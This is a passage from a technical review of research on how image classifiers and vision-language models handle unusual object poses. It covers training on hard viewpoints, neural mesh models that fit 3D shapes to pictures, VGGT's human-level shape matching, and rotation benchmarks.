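| MIRO | 33.0% → 35.4% | 42.3% → 50.0% | 48.1% → 46.4% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% → 67.8% | 75.2% → 77.3% | 79.1% → 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.8% → 65.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0% → 50.3% | 74.5% → 71.3% | 81.8% → 77.0% |
| Sketches | 53.6% → 45.8% | 63.2% → 61.9% | 68.9% → 64.4% |

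The largest gains are on ImageNet-V+, but its objects come from a collection that also supplied training views, so the networks may have trained on some of the same objects. OpenCLIP's gains of 5 to 6 points on OOD-CV photographs are better evidence. MetaCLIP, the strongest of the three models, lost about 2 points on both OOD-CV and MIRO.

Ruan and colleagues describe the drop in performance on other images as minimal, citing an average loss of 2.6 points for the smaller OpenCLIP model on five tests of unfamiliar images. That average includes an 8-point gain on one test, which offsets losses of 8 to 11 points on sketches and artistic renditions. The higher ImageNet scores are also weak evidence that the models kept their ordinary performance, because the team mixed ImageNet's training photographs into the new data.

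The extra pictures accounted for only part of the gain. Training the larger OpenCLIP model on them with only the caption-matching loss raised its average accuracy on four tests of unusual views by 2.6 points, while the full method raised it by 8.9. Choosing the outlying views mattered much less. In a comparison with the smaller model, pulling the most distant views toward the anchor gave an average of 52.6%, compared with 51.9% for pulling together randomly chosen views.

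A better encoder should also help chatbots that rely on it, so the team put a retrained CLIP encoder into LLaVA, a vision-language model. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA named the correct category in its descriptions of 26.4% of ImageNet-V+ renderings, up from 20.4%. On OOD-CV photographs of unusual poses, its score only rose from 46.4% to 46.5%, so the benefit did not carry over to real photographs.

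The training data covers about 1,600 categories, and none of these tests isolates categories missing from it. CLIP can attempt any category that has a name, but it is unknown whether its new tolerance to viewpoint changes extends to objects unlike those in the training views. The renderings also show objects only from the upper hemisphere, so they contain few undersides.

### Training on the worst views

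A network trained on random views may rarely encounter the views that are hardest for it to recognize. Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for these views and trains the network on them. Alcorn and colleagues had already tried training on difficult poses, but according to Ruan and colleagues, this helped only with objects the network had trained on.

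VIAT's objective is

min over *W* of Σᵢ max over *p*ᵢ of [average loss(*W*, *p*ᵢ) + *λH*(*p*ᵢ)]

*W* stands for the network's weights and *p*ᵢ for a distribution of viewpoints around object *i*. The inner search, "max", looks for viewpoints where the network does badly. *H* is the entropy term from ViewFool's search. The outer update, "min", changes the weights to reduce the loss on pictures from those viewpoints. The two alternate as follows:

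1. For each training object, a program learns a radiance field.
2. The inner search describes the bad viewpoints with 15 bell-shaped curves instead of ViewFool's one. It starts with 50 rounds of 100 viewpoints each.
3. The program draws viewpoints from the resulting distributions and renders them. About half the time it uses the distribution of another object in the same category, since objects of one kind tend to have similar bad viewpoints.
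4. The outer update trains the network on these renderings mixed with ImageNet photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32.
5. Before the next pass, the search runs for ten more rounds, but only on one object per category.

Searching again for every object on every pass would take too long. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the new search takes three minutes per object on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for ViewFool. Even so, the later Omniview-Tuning paper gives a figure of about 400 processor hours for training ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects.

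The team made 1,000 three-dimensional models, ten in each of 100 ImageNet categories, and used 90% of them for training and the rest for testing. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of these categories and on bad views found by the search. For comparison, it includes networks trained on renderings from usual or random viewpoints.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad views |
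|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Usual views added | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Random views added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT greatly improved accuracy on bad views with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs. Training on random views gave about half of ResNet-50's improvement and 70% of ViT-B/16's, so much of the benefit came from seeing more sides of each object. The VIAT-trained networks scored almost the same, 59.8% and 82.8%, when ViewFool's older search chose the views, so they had not simply learned to resist one kind of search.

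The team reports scores on random views of rendered objects only for networks trained without VIAT, so the effect of VIAT on views that no search selected has to be judged from other collections. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.9% on MIRO, from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D and from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet. On videos of five kinds of real object, including shoes and cameras, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 5.5 points. A network can therefore improve by 50 points on renderings from difficult viewpoints but hardly at all on photographs taken in people's homes. The photographs show less extreme views, but they also contain clutter and lighting that renderings of single objects don't prepare a network for.

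Training and test objects also overlap in the best-known result, ViT-B/16's 75.49% on ImageNet-V+. That test was built on the same 1,000 computer models, most of which the network had trained on. The table reports a fairer test, with new objects from categories the network had trained on. The tests on other collections also included only categories that overlapped with the training set. None of these results shows that a network trained on bad views of sofas and hot dogs would do better with a category it had seen only in photographs. Ibrahim and colleagues found that varying the pose of some classes helped only very similar ones, which is a reason not to assume it would.

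The team also calculated a guarantee for small changes of viewpoint. They averaged a classifier's output over slightly shifted cameras, then used the top label's lead over the next-best label to calculate the certified radius, which is how far the camera can move without changing the answer. VIAT raised the average radius from 0.105 to 0.150 for ResNet-50 and from 0.167 to 0.201 for ViT-B/16. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to turning the camera by between 3° and 18°, depending on the axis. The guarantee starts from an ordinary view of the object, so it does not cover unusual poses such as a bus on its roof.

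New training images raised the vision transformer's accuracy on bad views of new objects from 29% to 83% without a change of architecture. This suggests that the model had failed because its training data lacked such views, not because it could not represent the objects. New training images also removed most of the failure on objects in unusual surroundings, again without a change of architecture.

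### Fitting a model to the picture

Neural mesh models give networks more information about three-dimensional shape, which Alcorn and colleagues suggested they need. The models interpret a picture by trying to reproduce it, an approach called analysis by synthesis. A mesh is a surface made of connected points. In *NeMo* (2021), each point has a learned list of numbers describing how an encoder represents that part of the object. The mesh can be as crude as a simple box standing in for a car.

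NeMo estimates the pose of an object whose category is already known. RCNet, a system that Zhao and colleagues set out in an appendix, uses the same idea to name objects:

1. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of features.
2. For each category, the program places the box at some pose and renders its features into a second grid.
3. It compares the two grids and adjusts the pose step by step to reduce the difference.
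4. It answers with the category whose box fits best.

The misfit at pose *α* is

Σ ‖*f*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ(*α*)‖² + Σ ‖*f*ⱼ − *b*‖²

The first sum covers the part of the picture behind the rendered box, where *f*ᵢ is the picture's feature and *t*ᵢ(*α*) is the box's. The second covers the rest of the picture and compares it with a typical background feature *b*. Suppose the picture has features of 0.9 and 0.2 at two places on the object. If the bus model gives 1.0 and 0.1 at its best pose, its misfit there is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the sofa model gives 0.5 and 0.4 at its best pose, its misfit is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and the program classifies the object as a bus.

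This search is slow because the program has to repeat it for every category. NeMo takes 0.41 seconds to fit one object, so trying all 1,000 ImageNet categories at that speed would take nearly seven minutes per picture. RCNet avoids most of this computation by accepting an ordinary classifier's answer when its confidence is at least 95%. Otherwise it checks the classifier's three best guesses, and it runs a full search only if none of them fits well.

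### What the fit contributes

Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, tested both a simple version of classification by fit and a faster alternative. For the simple version, they trained a separate NeMo model for each category and chose the one with the smallest misfit. Their own system, NOVUM, stores about 1,100 features for each category, attached to soft blobs arranged in a box. During training, pose labels show which blob corresponds to which part of the picture. When it names an object, however, NOVUM ignores the box and the pose. At each place in the picture it finds the best match among the category's features and the background features, then adds up the matches:

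score = Σᵢ max(best match with the category, best match with the background)

The table compares the two with ordinary networks. The first four rows use PASCAL3D+ photographs of 12 categories, and three of those rows use versions with other objects pasted over part of the picture. The last row uses OOD-CV photographs.

| Test | Best ordinary network | NeMo, by fit | NOVUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pasted over the object | 99.4% | 88.0% | 99.5% |
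| 20–40% hidden | 95.3% | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| 40–60% hidden | 81.3% | 49.3% | 88.3% |
| 60–80% hidden | 50.9% | 22.3% | 59.2% |
| Unseen poses | 71.4% | 43.2% | 88.1% |

Plain NeMo, when used to classify objects by fit, did much worse than an ordinary network, mainly because its training did not make features differ between categories. RCNet adds training that separates the categories' features, and its results are better. When Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the category was right and the estimated pose was within 30° of the true one, RCNet scored 59.2% on partly hidden objects and ResNet-50 scored 24.9%.

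Other results from the same experiments cast doubt on whether explicit shape explains NOVUM's lead of almost 17 points on unseen poses. Its pose estimates were within 30° for only 24.8% of the photographs with unseen poses, so it identified most objects correctly without an accurate estimate of their pose. Its lead was larger on objects with unusual textures, at 90.1% to 61.4%, although explicit shape should help most with pose. Replacing the box with a sphere made almost no difference to accuracy.

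Replacing all of a category's features with a single one lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 44.0% on the most heavily hidden objects. Jesslen and colleagues take this as evidence that geometry matters during training. But the change removed both the features' spatial arrangement and more than a thousand separate features for parts, and either could explain the drop in accuracy. A system with many local features can still recognize a bus from its wheels when the rest is hidden or unfamiliar.

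The size of NOVUM's lead also depends on the comparison. ResNet-50 scored 61.2% on unseen poses in Jesslen and colleagues' test but 76.1% in Zhao and colleagues', where the pictures were cropped to the object and the training differed. Their results also conflict on whether NeMo estimates unseen poses better than ResNet-50. Zhao and colleagues report 56.9% for NeMo and 45.2% for ResNet-50, while Jesslen and colleagues report 35.3% and 50.5%.

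Skipping the search makes NOVUM fast. It classifies an object in about 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary networks, and needs 0.21 seconds if it also estimates the pose. Preparing the training data takes much longer. Zhao and colleagues' annotators needed about 15 minutes per image to label poses by hand, or around 2,000 hours for 7,983 images.

### Doing without pose labels

Recent work replaces human annotators with general-purpose encoders. *DINeMo* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural mesh model on photographs of cars without pose labels. The program renders a template car from several directions and matches its features to those in each photograph. The raw matches often confuse left and right, because a car's two sides look alike up close. The program therefore estimates the car's overall orientation from all the matches together, then gives less weight to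 matches with parts that would be hidden in that orientation.

The resulting model, DINeMo, estimated the pose of new cars to within 30° in 92.8% of photographs, compared with 97.9% for NOVUM, which trained with pose labels, and 82.3% for the best earlier method without labelled photographs. With 60% to 80% of the car hidden, DINeMo scored 43.9% and NOVUM 49.8%. Increasing the number of unlabelled photographs from 2,048 to 15,000 raised accuracy only slightly, from 93.1% to 93.7%. Guo and colleagues tested only cars and did not have the model name objects, so they did not show whether training without pose labels improves recognition.

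Their method still needs a template for the category. *Geometry Matters* (2026) does without one for a related task, finding corresponding parts in pictures of different objects. Its pipeline builds a mesh from a single photograph, adjusts the mesh's pose until the rendering matches the photograph, and compares rendered views with a separate estimate of orientation to determine which way the object faces. The pipeline has to infer the back of the object, which it may get wrong if the object is unusual.

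Automatically generated meshes and labels could extend neural mesh models from a dozen categories to many more. Each new category would still need its own stored features, because the system identifies objects by comparing them with stored models and can't recognize a category it has no model for.

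## Matching shapes across views and judging rotation

People can compare pictures of an object even if they can't name it. Given two photographs of an unfamiliar machine part, they can often tell that both show the same part and roughly how far it turned from one photograph to the other.

Naming an object, matching its shape across views and judging its rotation require different information. A viewer can name a school bus lying on its roof from its yellow paint and black lettering, or a bicycle half hidden in a hedge from its pedals. Other buses have the same paint, so to tell whether two photographs show the same bus, the viewer has to compare the sizes and positions of the windows, wheels and doors. Judging the rotation also requires knowing which way the bus faces in each photograph, and the paint doesn't help with this because it looks the same from every direction.

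The argument that networks represent objects differently from people is based on errors in naming. Naming tests this only indirectly, because a network could name a bus without any information about its shape, or represent its shape well and still give the wrong label. Tests of matching and rotation depend more directly on shape.

### Finding the odd one out

In *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested matching with more than 2,000 sets of three pictures. In each set, two pictures show one object from different viewpoints and the third shows a different object. In one version of the task, people picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw one picture and chose which of the other two showed the same object. More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials.

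Some pictures are photographs of real objects or invented figures called greebles. Others are gray renderings of animals, chairs, airplanes and faces on unrelated backgrounds, ShapeNet objects without surface texture, or computer-generated abstract shapes. In the ShapeNet trials, both objects always come from the same class, so recognizing that all three pictures show lamps doesn't help.

A random guess is right a third of the time in the first version and half the time in the second. To combine the two, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect performance 100%:

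normalized accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

People averaged 78%, which would mean answering 85% of three-way trials correctly. The best network, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%. The best version of CLIP scored 33%, and masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of pictures, did no better than chance.

DINOv2 was nearly as accurate as people on photographs of dissimilar objects, which people can probably tell apart by color or texture. It performed at chance on photographs of similar familiar objects. It was also nearly as accurate as people on one group of abstract shapes with no distinctive color or texture, so those cues don't fully explain its results.

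Viewing time affects matching as well as naming. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw such pictures for less than 100 milliseconds did about as well as networks. People with damage to the brain areas that combine information from successive glances also did about as well as networks.

### A network trained on several views

In February 2026, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa used pictures from this collection to test multi-view models, which learn to predict camera positions, depth or correspondences from several images of one scene. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* reports a normalized accuracy of 83.0% for one of these models, VGGT, and 78.9% for more than 300 people, a difference that was not statistically significant across the 21 groups of trials. DINOv2-Large, which processes each picture separately, scored 28.5%.

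Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, describe the model as a fairly standard transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters. It processes pictures in three stages:

1. DINOv2 turns each picture into lists of numbers, one list per patch.
2. A long series of layers alternates between comparing patches within each picture and comparing patches across all the pictures.
3. The output layers predict the camera's position and direction for each picture, the distance to every visible point, and where a chosen point in one picture appears in the others.

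VGGT's design does not specify how points move when a camera or object turns. The network learned this from scenes with known depths and camera positions, including CO3D's videos filmed while walking around objects, scans of rooms and a large set of 3D models made by artists. It was not trained to name objects or decide whether two pictures match.

VGGT also predicts a confidence for each of its depth estimates. If *e* is the error at one pixel and *c* the confidence, the main part of the training loss for that pixel is

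*c* × *e* − *α* log *c*

where *α* is a fixed weight. The first term makes errors cost more when confidence is high, and the second penalizes low confidence. For a given error, the loss is lowest when *c* = *α*/*e*, so training produces high confidence where errors tend to be small. With *α* = 0.2, for example, the best confidence is 2 for a typical error of 0.1 and 0.5 for a typical error of 0.4.

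Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa used this confidence to pick the odd one out without further training. They gave VGGT the three pictures two at a time and averaged the confidence over each pair. Two views of one object should fit together better than views of two different objects, so they chose the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence. Suppose the averages are 9 for pictures A and A′, 5 for A and B, and 6 for A′ and B. The pairs that include B average 5.5, compared with 7 for A and 7.5 for A′, so B is the odd one out.

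High confidence alone doesn't prove that two pictures match, because VGGT was trained only on sets of pictures that each showed a single scene. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) reports that leading reconstruction models "hallucinate geometric support" for sets of pictures that don't belong together. The odd-one-out task avoids much of this problem, because the mismatched pairs only need lower confidence than the matching pair. Deciding whether a single pair matches would require a reliable confidence cutoff.

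### What explains VGGT's score

VGGT processes the pictures in a single pass, while people took three to four seconds per trial on average, so a network with a fixed number of steps can do as well on this task as people who have time to look. VGGT also reached this level without built-in geometry, which weakens the claim that ordinary networks cannot represent shape well enough to perform as well as people.

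Training on several views doesn't guarantee this result. The team also tested the multi-view models DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, and none reached human accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe VGGT's training data as broadly comparable to MASt3R's in size and diversity, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain why VGGT did better than MASt3R.

DINOv2's low score depends partly on how the researchers extracted an answer. They got the 28.5% figure by measuring the similarity between its outputs for the three pictures. In 2024, the same version scored 40% when Bonnen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on similar trials to distinguish "same" from "different". *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) found that the middle layers of encoders like DINOv2 do better on mental rotation than the final ones.

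VGGT receives images only through DINOv2, whose weights Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa describe as frozen. If the weights are frozen, DINOv2's patch features already contain the information needed to match shapes at a human level, and VGGT's later layers make it usable.

An ordinary encoder with a trained readout can sometimes match people's average performance. In *GIQ* (2025), people and networks judged whether two pictures showed the same polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. On pairs chosen to be hard, people averaged 68% and a readout trained on SigLIP's output scored about 69%. Even so, 68% of the participants scored higher than the readout. On easy pairs, people averaged 97.6%.

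### Errors and response times

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa tested whether people and VGGT had trouble with the same trials. For each trial, they took VGGT's confidence for the pair it treated as matching and subtracted its average confidence for the other two pairs. In the example above, this margin is 9 − 5.5 = 3.5. They sorted the trials into 30 groups by margin. People's accuracy was 63.0% in the group with the smallest margins and 92.5% in the group with the largest, and the correlation between margin and accuracy across groups was 0.83.

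Researchers compared people's response times with the earliest of 24 layers at which comparing VGGT's features gave the right answer and kept giving it in every later layer. People took about 3.2 seconds on the fastest group of trials and 4.2 seconds on the slowest. Response times rose by about 31 milliseconds with each additional layer, and the correlation across groups of trials was 0.80.

Averaging over groups removes much of the variation between individual trials, which makes these correlations look stronger. When the team controlled for VGGT's confidence, the correlation between layer and response time was only 0.159, or about 2.5% of the variation. They acknowledge that trial difficulty may explain the relationship, since a hard trial could take people longer and require more of VGGT's layers even if people and VGGT solve it differently.

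VGGT's attention suggests how it does the task. For a point on a chair in one picture, a middle layer gives the most weight to the same part of the chair in the other picture. The researchers chose these points by hand, so this is an illustration rather than a test.

The team also lists differences between VGGT and people. People move their eyes from one part of a picture to another, while VGGT processes everything at once. VGGT learned from depth measurements that differ from the cues people get from having two eyes. It also learned from camera positions in one shared coordinate system, whereas people sense their own movement. VGGT's accuracy therefore doesn't show that people learn about shape in the same way.

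### Judging how far an object has turned

VGGT's training includes estimating the rotation between two cameras, but the model can still get the angle wrong. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), VGGT recovered the rotation between two views of an object in 41 of 80 pairs, as judged by eye. A vision-language model, which could use a separate imagery module to turn one view up to 12 times, aligned 14 of the 80 pairs.

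*Rotated, but How Far?* introduced OR-Bench in October 2026 to study this ability in vision-language models. Its 2,109 questions use photographs taken every 5° of 73 products on a turntable. All rotations are about the vertical axis, and the researchers excluded objects that look the same from several sides. Five people each answered 628 questions. The table covers six of the benchmark's eight tasks.

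| Task | Chance | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50.0% | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the turn below, equal to or above 90°? | 33.3% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 11.1% | 21.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Which of two turns is larger, or are they equal? | 33.3% | 41.7% | 56.4% | 72.1% |
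| Which picture shows the object after a stated turn? | 25.0% | 29.8% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

Detecting a turn is easier than it sounds because the two pictures are identical whenever the object hasn't turned, so a model can answer correctly by detecting any difference between them. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored well above chance on some of the harder tasks but far below people on most of them. OR-Bench's results don't include the stronger models released since.

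When three open models had to choose an exact angle, between 91.8% and 99.6% of their answers were 0°, 90° or 180°, although these angles were correct only a third of the time. The share was just as high without the pictures, so the preference seems to come mainly from the models' training on text. People were often wrong too, but they usually confused neighboring angles such as 30° and 45°.

The models' internal representations contain more information about rotation than their answers reflect, so some of their errors come from how they use visual information rather than from a lack of it. In all three models, a linear readout of the representation just before the answer distinguished small, medium and large rotations better than the model itself did. The team then trained a small decoder on other collections to estimate rotation from each model's vision encoder, and gave the estimate to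 the model as text. With no change to its weights, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the same three-way question rose from 40.7% to 66.7%, and its average over all eight tasks rose from 46.8% to 58.0%, above GPT-5.4's 54.4%.

### Rotation in the picture plane

An in-plane rotation hides no surfaces, but vision-language models often fail to predict how a picture will look afterward. In June 2026, *Readable Yet Unpredictable* tested nine open models on pictures of 342 short character strings that can also be read upside down. For example, 86 becomes 98 after a half turn. Seven of the models read at least 89% of the strings correctly in both orientations. No model scored above 6.14% when given only the original picture and asked what it would read after a half turn.

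Models also struggled when the researchers typed the strings as text, so this failure isn't purely visual. But a second test used drawings and icons whose meaning changes when they are turned upside down. The models had to pick the rotated version of a picture from four candidates. They scored between 17.6% and 26.5%, and guessing would score about 25%.

People find some in-plane rotation tasks trivial. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tested nine people on whether one written character was a rotated copy of another. They made no errors on any of the five character sets, which included Armenian and Malayalam script, and took less than three seconds per pair on average.

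Turning the whole picture can also disrupt a model's estimate of an object's orientation. In *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (September 2026), Liang, Liu and colleagues trained a vision-language model to find a described object in a scene and estimate its orientation. On three sets of upright photographs, between 30% and 32% of its estimates were within 15° of the correct orientation. That share fell to 0.05% when they turned the photographs by 90° or 270°, and to 16.7% when they turned them upside down.

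After a quarter turn, the model's estimate of which way was up was wrong by about 84° on average. Liang and colleagues conclude that it relies on scenes being upright, and suggest training it on rotated pictures or giving it the direction of gravity. This result is for a single fine-tuned model, and specialized systems can be much better at estimating orientation in ordinary photographs. When choosing among eight horizontal directions, the model was right 64.8% of the time. SAM3D, which reconstructs an object's shape from a photograph, was right 96.3% of the time, but its task was easier because it didn't have to find the object from a description.

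Human scores also vary widely between rotation tasks. In *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), people scored 90.0% on two-dimensional rotation and 79.2% on three-dimensional rotation. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), they scored 46.4% on 90° mental rotation and 45.8% on 180°, while models scored from 3.5% to 40.1% on the 90° task. People can name nearly every object in an unusual pose yet do poorly on tests like these, so a model's poor rotation score is weak evidence that it would fail to name objects in unusual poses.

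### Whether matching shapes helps with naming

A network that can match an overturned bus to an upright picture of the same bus could copy that picture's label, but the labelled pictures usually show other buses. The odd-one-out test requires a network to tell two chairs apart, while naming requires it to treat both as chairs. The test also shows both views at once, while naming relies on what the network has learned from earlier pictures.

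According to *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), the image generator Stable Diffusion represents the meaning of object parts well but is not consistent across views of the same object. VGGT might have the opposite weakness, since its training does not require it to group different buses together. Wang and colleagues also report that its reconstructions get worse when the input pictures are strongly rotated, so it may not handle every unusual pose.

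Training a network to represent different views of an object more alike does not reliably improve naming. Omniview-Tuning, which trains networks this way, helped OpenCLIP but not MetaCLIP to name real objects in unusual poses. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa did not test naming, so this is the closest evidence.

A more direct test would be to train the same kind of simple readout on DINOv2's features and on VGGT's later layers, using only upright pictures, and then compare how well the two readouts name rotated objects. Removing the objects' texture would show whether any advantage for VGGT came from shape, and searching for each object's hardest poses would show whether the advantage held there too. If matching helps with naming, the VGGT readout should name an object more reliably in the poses where VGGT can match it to an upright view.

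VGGT's later layers add computation and training data as well as experience with related views. To separate these effects, researchers could train a second copy of VGGT on the same pictures one at a time, so it never compares two views of a scene. If the original named rotated objects more accurately than this copy, learning from related views would be the likely cause.
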